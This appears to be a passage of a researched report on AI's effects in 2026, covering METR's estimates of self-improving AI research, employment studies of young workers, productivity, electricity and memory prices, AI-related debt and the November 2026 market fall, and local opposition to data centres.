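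Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but appear to be getting stronger. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the estimates behind the calculation "very loose" in their note for METR. The most uncertain link is how much an increase in models' abilities speeds up the search for better methods. They consider several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and of compute for training, experiments and running agents. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

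In its assessment, METR saw no sign that methods, training compute, chips for experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Zvi takes this as support for a simple extrapolation in which full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has no confidence that its current view is final.

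The doubled pace could come from a loop above or below the threshold. If AI made staff 12 times as productive and their productivity then stopped rising, progress would stay at about twice the old pace. Under the assumed exponent of 0.3, doubling the pace again would require another tenfold gain, to about 120 times the original productivity. That gain would be hard to reach with AI that only assists researchers, because each researcher has limited time to direct agents and judge their results. Models that could replace researchers would remove that limit, but running them would use chips that their experiments also need.

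## Checking the effects on jobs, output and prices

AI can advance quickly inside a few companies without changing much for anyone else. Its wider effects depend on how other employers use the models and how the building boom changes demand for workers, electricity and chips. The best data on jobs come from the United States, where hiring is weak but unemployment is low.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 in total. After those revisions, employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November. Yet Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that the unemployment rate was 4.0%,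 down from 4.5% a year earlier.

Retirements and stricter immigration policy explain much of this combination. According to Head Topics' *US Job Growth Slows in November with 90,000 Payrolls Added*, the economy now needs zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with population growth, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. The job totals show no sign of mass job losses, but they are poor evidence about AI's effects, because a shrinking supply of workers can hide weak demand for them.

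### Separating AI from other causes

Economists usually begin by rating how exposed each occupation is to AI. One common index, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, used GPT-4 to estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take over or speed up. Researchers then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release:

relative change = (exposed jobs after / exposed jobs before) / (other jobs after / other jobs before) − 1

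The result measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. That is a strong assumption for late 2022. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, many offices had switched to remote work, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that year also stopped US companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

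Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. They can compare age groups within the same occupation, since a general slump there should affect experienced workers too. They can also check whether the gap remains among occupations that are equally open to remote work or equally sensitive to interest rates.

### The gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied these checks to records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It found no widespread job displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at the companies in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

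Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Most of those affected were therefore never hired, so they don't appear in layoff figures.

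The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those where they mostly use it for help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in delegated use, and the link weakened with age. Employment showed no such decline as use for help increased. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself contributes to lower employment, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

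The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about 0.5 percentage points a month up to then and by about 0.4 afterwards. Its growth has not sped up, even though the best models were improving faster. This may be because employers take time to respond to new models.

The next table shows how the estimate changes when the researchers account for other explanations. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

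| Other explanation accounted for | Employment gap, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, although Google economists had blamed them, according to Fortune (2026). The interest-rate measure is based on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office work.

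Education matters much more. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt the occupations that hire them even without AI. But AI may also be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't separate these two explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. A gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

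Earlier over-hiring explains some of the fall. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took relative employment well below its earlier level. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations also changes the result little.

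The most serious doubt is about the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey, whose range includes zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not prove that AI caused the gap.

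### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced people. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

When Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either went with a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. For example, compared with construction carpenters, about one in every 20 new hires for financial analyst jobs had switched from a junior to a senior worker. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect persisted, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often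 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two explanations are hard to separate because occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be easier to do from home. The rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, so they share about 59% of their variation (0.77²), and the result depends heavily on the jobs where they differ. For example, bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while many lawyers and therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI.

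In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, even where remote work was impractical. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to Lambert and Schindler's use of data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. The studies also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

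The timing of the decline in junior hiring supports Lambert and Schindler. Forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Something else must have started the decline, though AI could have prolonged it. The New York Fed estimates that up to 64% of the post-pandemic increase in young people's unemployment is connected to jobs that people can do from home, according to Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026).

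Lambert and Schindler use data that end in 2025, and they don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs. Remote work and AI may also be connected causes, because companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, unemployment should have jumped when the class of 2026 started looking for jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checks for such a jump in official survey data on graduates aged 22 to 25. It compares June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

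Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate, and still found no significant increase.

Both this result and the 19% gap could be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a less exposed occupation, which widens the gap without adding to unemployment. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. Comparing graduates with non-graduates could also hide an effect if graduates take jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have had.

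Graduates' job prospects were already poor before that summer. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) puts unemployment in June at 5.7% for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1% for all workers. But EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but by an uncertain amount. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* quotes the economist Jed Kolko, who calls the research "collectively inconclusive", and reports that the Stanford researchers now think meaningful effects of AI may have begun as late as 2024.

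### Adoption by firms and effects on profit

A later start would fit the adoption figures better. In September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. So few firms could hardly have caused a broad fall in hiring by then, unless many employees were using AI without their employers' knowledge.

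The bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so the 2023 figure is not comparable with recent ones. On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If the odds of a firm using AI keep growing at the same rate, which produces an S-shaped curve, the share will reach 50% in late 2029. Neither path is nearly as fast as the progress in the benchmark charts, although the survey counts a firm that barely uses AI the same as one that relies on it.

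Large companies have adopted AI agents faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies that already benefited may have gained more, which that share would not show.

### Productivity and growth

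Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. Productivity can rise because workers use AI, but also because companies install more equipment or because low-productivity businesses close. The quarterly figures are also noisy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a fall in the first quarter of 2025 and growth at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third. AI use can't have changed enough in six months to explain that swing, so a single strong quarter is poor evidence of an AI boom.

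Estimates of the long-run productivity gain depend mostly on how many tasks AI will affect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of output and cut their costs by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different assumptions in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a median estimate of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates were made before AI agents could work for hours.

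Spending on AI also raises output directly, whether or not the models make anyone more productive. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending and then subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $1 million on servers and $800,000 of that is for imported equipment, investment rises by $1 million but GDP rises by only $200,000. Ignoring imports can therefore make AI's contribution to GDP look several times too large.

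The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. His figure covers more than AI and does not subtract imports. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, allowed for imports and estimated that AI investment contributed close to zero to growth in 2025. AI investment's true contribution depends on how much of the equipment is imported, and official statistics don't record AI equipment imports separately.

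Buildings are easier to count because the work is done locally. US data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). The increase of about $50 billion equals roughly 0.15% of a US economy of more than $30 trillion, which is noticeable for one type of building but far too small to account for most of the country's growth.

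### Electricity bills and memory prices

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of those costs. A data centre that buys another billion kilowatt-hours lowers the figure to 9.1 cents. If serving it requires $200 million a year in new lines and power stations, and all customers share that cost, the figure rises to 10.9 cents.

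Studies have found both effects. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle (2025) found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. Much of that period came before the largest AI data centres.

The large estimate comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of these payments for the year beginning June 2025, or 63% of the total. That is about $12 a month for each person in the region, although businesses pay a large part of it. The effect was so large because supply was short and new power stations take years to build, so the estimate shouldn't be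 applied to regions with spare capacity.

The memory shortage affects buyers almost everywhere. Manufacturers have shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, leaving less ordinary memory for phones and computers. In February 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to nearly double in one quarter.

Retail prices rise by much less than memory prices. If memory makes up 15% of a laptop's price, doubling the cost of memory raises that price by about 15% when the maker passes on the whole increase. If households spend 1% of their budgets on such devices, their overall cost of living rises by about 0.15%. Someone who needs a new laptop will notice the increase, but it accounts for little of general inflation.

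### Who has gained and who has lost

The evidence of harm is strongest for young people looking for their first job in occupations exposed to AI. Employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same kinds of jobs. Women's occupations are more exposed than men's at every age, and in the ADP sample employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men.

For young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell most in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may also have more of the technology and remote jobs that were already in trouble.

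Construction and factory workers have gained from the building boom. In the first ten months of 2026, construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000, according to The Straits Times. AI investment accounts for only part of this growth, and factories had not replaced the 113,000 jobs they cut in 2025.

Corporate profits have risen sharply in 2026, while pay has mostly not kept up with inflation, according to The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs in November* (2026). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that average hourly pay rose by only 3.0% in the year to November. These figures don't separate AI's effect from that of tariffs, interest rates or weak hiring.

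AI's effect on different income groups is harder to judge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations. Higher electricity prices take a larger share of income from poorer households. No study discussed here combines pay, bills and investment gains to show whether AI leaves a typical household better or worse off.

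The ADP study also covers new and small firms poorly. It includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, but businesses with fewer than 20 provided more than half of US job gains over the past year, according to The Business Times. Some jobs lost at larger companies may have reappeared at firms outside the study. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses from a new technology show up before the jobs it creates, so early data could make the overall effect look worse than it will be.

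The opposite error is also possible. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asks how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks juniors used to learn from. A company that hires fewer 22-year-olds today saves money immediately but may not notice a shortage of experienced 32-year-olds until the mid-2030s.

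## Tracing the financial exposure

People whose jobs AI never affects can still lose money on it, for example through a pension fund that owns Nvidia shares or an insurer that has lent to a data-centre company. They could lose money even if the technology works well, because investors have already paid for years of expected sales, and those sales may be too small or come too late to cover the cost.

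### Who pays and who holds the claims

Hyperscalers are the few technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest data centres. They paid for the first years of the AI boom mostly out of their own cash flow. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Its paper *All chips in!* attributes this shift to the speed and scale of the planned building.

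| Source of money | Who loses if the investment fails | What repayment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own cash flow | Its shareholders | Profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services |
| Bonds | Pension funds, insurers and bond funds | The company's overall health and its ability to borrow again |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) | The funds' investors, and banks that lend to the funds | Often, rent from the data centre's tenant |
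| Supplier financing | The chip maker's shareholders | Whether the chip maker's customer finds paying customers |

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, meaning those judged less likely to default. Hyperscalers, chip makers and data-centre operators are together borrowing more than the UK government.

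The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as part of this total. The total is not a forecast of losses, since a company that honours a purchase commitment gets chips or electricity in return. But the company has to pay even if it no longer needs them.

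Some of these commitments are hard for outsiders to see. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $20 billion data centre without adding to its debt. A separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, borrows the money and builds the site. The hyperscaler leases the site and guarantees the lenders a minimum value for it if the hyperscaler moves out. The debt appears in the vehicle's accounts, while the hyperscaler reports only a lease and a guarantee. If demand for AI falls and the hyperscaler leaves, it must pay on the guarantee just when its sales are weak.

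Supplier financing has a similar weakness. Nvidia invests in start-ups that buy its chips, and it backs some customers' obligations. If it puts $1 billion into a start-up that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $1 billion in sales even if the start-up has no customers. *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession* (Chittum, 2026) reports worries that Nvidia's role as a "central bank" for start-ups may hide the true state of demand. Such financing can be sound when the customer has real buyers and lacks only cash. But in the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

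Many of these payment chains start with OpenAI, a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that the company has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is almost $190 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target.

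These figures come from unnamed sources, and The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify them. But Reuters had separately reported $50 billion for September, so the earlier press figure of nearly $70 billion for that month looks far too high.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by almost half from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. The loss in dollars still grew, from about $10 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would cover about three years of losses at this rate, but OpenAI can't pay for the promised computing without much higher revenue or more money from investors.

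### A break-even example

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI data centres, of which $65 billion goes on servers and networking and $35 billion on buildings and power equipment. The servers last six years and the buildings 20. This split in spending and the servers' life roughly match Alphabet's. Lenders and shareholders require a return of 8% a year. The company keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

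The yearly payment that recovers a cost C over n years, with a return of r, is

yearly payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

This gives $14.1 billion a year for the servers and $3.6 billion for the buildings, or about $17.6 billion in total. At a 60% margin, the company needs 17.6/0.6, or about $29 billion, in revenue every year.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| As above | $29 billion |
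| Required return of 10% instead of 8% | $32 billion |
| Margin of 40% instead of 60% | $44 billion |
| Servers last three years instead of six | $48 billion |
| All three changes | $76 billion |

Chip life and the margin matter much more than the interest rate. A chip may run for six years but earn little after three if newer chips do the same work for less. Price competition between AI developers could reduce the margin. But chip rents rose in early 2026, and even old chips can stay profitable in a shortage.

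The four largest spenders plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes to AI, the AI investment would require about $143 billion in yearly revenue under the original assumptions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest reported revenue run rates total about $115 billion. If investment reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and the same share goes to AI, the two years of AI investment would together require about $340 billion in yearly revenue, about three times the two developers' current total.

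The comparison is rough, because it leaves nothing for the developers' own staff and profits but also ignores what hyperscalers earn from other cloud customers and from using AI in their own products. AI revenue has recently grown fast enough to triple in two years. Such growth isn't guaranteed, as OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn shows, although customers may be moving to Anthropic instead of spending less on AI.

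### Concentration in shares and profits

The ten biggest US companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and eight of them are technology companies, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has $4,000 in ten companies. If those ten fell by 30% and the rest didn't move, the fund would lose 12%. US shares also make up three-quarters of the value of stock markets in developed countries, so savers elsewhere have much of the same exposure.

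Profits are concentrated too. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* cites some estimates that Nvidia and the memory maker Micron alone accounted for a third of the S&P 500's profit growth in the third quarter. Because the index's growth came disproportionately from chips, other companies' shares may offer less protection against a fall in AI than they appear to.

Falling share prices can affect the wider economy by making households feel poorer and spend less. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that a sharp fall could hurt UK household wealth, The Edge Singapore reported. If US households lost $5 trillion and cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $150 billion, or about 0.5% of US output. A $5 trillion market loss would probably reduce spending by less than that, because foreigners own part of the US market. The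 richest tenth of US households own the great majority of shares, so they would bear most of the direct loss. Poorer households would be more exposed to any job losses that followed.

### The fall of November 2026

The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October 2026, when its companies were worth roughly $70 trillion in total. By 20 November, their combined value had fallen by about $8 trillion.

| Date | Event | Market movement |
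|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | – |
| 16–20 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public at $83 each | Companies in the Nasdaq composite lose over $4 trillion; Nvidia falls 23% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | S&P 500 rises about 5%, Nasdaq 6.5% and Nvidia almost a third |
| 24–25 November | Selling resumes | Nvidia falls 5.9%, then 3.9%; Anthropic trades as low as $75.66 |
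| 1 December | AI shares recover | S&P 500 rises for a third day; Anthropic reaches $110.76 |
| 4 December | Report that OpenAI is missing its revenue target | By 10:10 a.m., Nasdaq is down 2.4%, Nvidia 8.2% and CoreWeave 12.2% |

Huang resigned after revelations of extramarital affairs. One was with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that US officials have accused her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Huang says he does not believe he gave her sensitive information.

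The following week, Nvidia reported more than $100 billion in quarterly revenue for the first time, yet its shares kept falling. The board first insisted that Huang had no future at the company, then voted unanimously to bring him back. President Donald Trump had pressed for Huang's return and told CNBC, "I convinced them." Trump owns millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, according to CBS News' *Stocks plummet as Jensen Huang rebound rally fades*. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he was unaware of that stake and did not believe Trump expected anything in return.

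Anthropic's offering was the largest ever. Hindustan Times puts it at $81 billion, but dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026) puts it at about $107 billion. By 3 December the shares were near $121, which valued the company at about $1.6 trillion. They fell 6.9% the next morning, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

Even after the November losses, the S&P 500 was about 8% higher on 2 December than at the start of the year. But an investor who bought Nvidia at its October peak had lost about a third of their money by then.

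### Separating the causes

Analysts named several causes for the fall, but it began after 6 October, before the midterm elections and Huang's resignation, so neither event can have started it. According to newmoney's *OpenAI*, Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, blamed the whole October and November sell-off on fears that AI was earning less than expected and that companies would therefore cut investment.

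The Nvidia scandal made the fall worse. The rally on 23 November restored about $3 trillion to the S&P 500, nearly a third of it in Nvidia, so investors cared who ran the company. But some of that jump came from traders who had bet against Nvidia and had to buy shares quickly to limit their losses. Micron, which had no leadership crisis, had also fallen by nearly 24% in the week before Huang's return, about as much as Nvidia. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* attributes a $1.5 trillion loss in Nvidia's value to the scandal, probably overstating its effect.

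Investors began to worry about the Trump administration's proposal for new tariffs on 14 major trading partners only after Huang's return, so it can help explain the selling on 25 November but not the larger losses before that date. The election result may have added to the earlier losses, because investors expected a Democratic Congress to resist new data centres.

Inflation and interest rates had been a problem for much longer. War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz in late February, and oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Prices fell after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June but later rose again. Brent crude was $103 on 3 November, according to a price list in Financial News' *What did the Bank of England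 say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

US consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, and 3.3% higher without food and energy, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Ta Nea's *Μεικτά πρόσημα στη Wall Street* (2026) reports that at the start of December the US government was paying more than 5% to borrow for ten years. Traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point the following week.

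Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for distant profits. If investors require an 8% annual return, a dollar of profit in ten years is worth 46 cents now, and if they require 10%, it is worth 39 cents. AI companies are especially exposed because investors expect much of their profit to come far in the future. Krishna Guha of Evercore ISI said that AI stress "is not mostly due to the Fed" but that its timing was no coincidence.

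On the morning of 4 December, a weak jobs report eased fears of higher interest rates and most US shares rose, but AI shares fell sharply after the report on OpenAI's revenue. Rate fears can't explain that day's losses, though Huang's Senate testimony the day before may have contributed.

### What bond prices add

Bond prices help to check this explanation because they depend less on hopes for growth than share prices do. A bondholder gains little if a company does very well but loses heavily if it can't repay, so the extra interest that lenders demand depends mainly on the risk of default.

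CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rents them to other companies. In April it issued notes due in 2031, and on 25 November they traded near 72 cents on the dollar, a record low. A one-point rise in general interest rates would lower their price by only about four cents, so most of the 28-cent discount reflects doubts about CoreWeave itself.

Suppose holders of CoreWeave's note would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, and the note would otherwise be worth its full value. A price of 72 cents then implies a 47% chance of default, because the 28-cent discount is about 47% of the 60 cents holders would lose. Investors expect a lower chance than that, because they also want a reward for taking the risk, but they still see a substantial danger that CoreWeave won't repay in full.

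Stronger borrowers were under much less pressure. The extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds was near its highest since May 2025, which indicates that lenders were cautious but not panicking. It barely moved on the day Huang returned, and lenders kept demanding more from Oracle and SpaceX afterwards. Lenders were therefore worried mostly about debt and future sales. The rating agency S&P did respond to the Nvidia affair, warning that it might lower the company's AA rating because of weaknesses in its management and governance.

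On 1 December, Amazon sought $13 billion through notes convertible into shares. The data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer the same day, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Money was still available for AI projects, but Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds had become more selective. A healthy hyperscaler can pay more or delay a project, but a company like CoreWeave, which must keep borrowing, has fewer choices.

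### Official warnings

In July, the Bank of England found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for governments or other businesses to borrow, but it had grown more concerned by November. Its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 said that AI investment may be contributing to higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates worldwide. If so, the AI boom would be adding directly to the strain on households and governments that own no AI shares. The Bank did not estimate the size of the effect, and it attributed the rise in UK government borrowing costs mainly to energy prices and resilient growth.

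The November report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to another. Hedge funds are an important link between the markets for shares and government bonds because they have borrowed heavily to buy both. A large loss on AI shares could force them to sell bonds to raise cash, which would lower bond prices and make it more expensive for governments to borrow. According to the July report, markets expect AI-driven growth to help make public debts affordable, and lenders could demand higher interest if they stopped expecting that growth.

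So far, the damage has stayed mostly within AI shares and the debt of weaker AI companies. The Bank found limited spillovers from the autumn's market falls and judged the UK financial system resilient. It also announced changes that would lower banks' capital requirements and free about £100 billion for lending. It probably would not have done so if it expected AI losses to overwhelm British banks soon.

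### Whether strong profits make this unlike 2000

The case against a repeat of the dot-com crash is that today's leading companies are very profitable. On 1 December the S&P 500 was valued at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest since 2023, compared with about 25 times in March 2000. Expected profits were therefore 5.9% of the share price, still above the yield on ten-year government bonds. In March 2000 they were about 4%, well below the bond yield. BlackRock Investment Institute, part of the world's largest asset manager, recommended holding more US shares after the November fall. Hyperscalers also have large businesses that would survive a slump in AI, while many internet start-ups had no such businesses.

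But the Bank of England still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after the fall, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The ratio of 17 is reassuring only if companies earn as much as expected. If earnings turned out 20% lower, investors would have paid about 21 times earnings.

Accounting rules also make profits look strongest while spending is rising. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of chips and the chip maker keeps half of that as profit. The chip maker records the $30 billion profit immediately, but the hyperscaler spreads the $60 billion cost over six years, at $10 billion a year. The two companies' combined profit rises by $20 billion in the first year, before customers have paid anything to use the chips.

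The effect reverses when purchases stop. The chip maker loses its $30 billion profit, while the hyperscaler still records a $10 billion cost each year. John Belton, a fund manager at Gabelli Funds, says investors now expect hyperscalers' spending to peak in 2027 and fall in 2028. If they are right, chip makers' profits could drop well before anyone knows whether the data centres will pay for themselves.

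## Tracing the political strain

AI can strain politics in three ways: voters can turn against it, governments can take too long to write rules for it, and rival countries can treat it as a race. Relieving one strain may worsen another, because a government that slows AI to satisfy its voters may fear that a rival won't do the same.

### Local opposition to data centres

Levy (2026) writes in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* that few Americans had heard of a data centre two years before the November 2026 midterms. Developers have since moved into rural areas in search of large sites, and their plans have united conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that needs millions of gallons of water in a state short of it.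 An environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity, challenged the well permits. A water lawyer running for county office as a Republican said farmers also feared for their water rights.

More than 500 local authorities had approved bans or temporary halts before the elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Texas paused grid approvals for large data centres in August 2026, and New York stopped issuing permits for them. The Texas pause matters most to the industry. The research firm GLJ expects the state to supply roughly a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. But analysts told reporters that some projects might move to other states, in which case local bans would affect where companies build more than how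 much they build.

President Trump has kept defending data centres. He said in August that a mayor or governor should want one because "the jobs are enormous" and so are the taxes. Critics reply that data centres create too few jobs to justify the tax breaks states offer.

### What the polls asked

In March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre, while only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant when asked in parallel wording. At about the same time, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that only 49% opposed new data centres, with about 30% choosing a neutral answer. The two results would match if nearly three-quarters of that neutral group leaned against data centres and had to pick a side in Gallup's poll.

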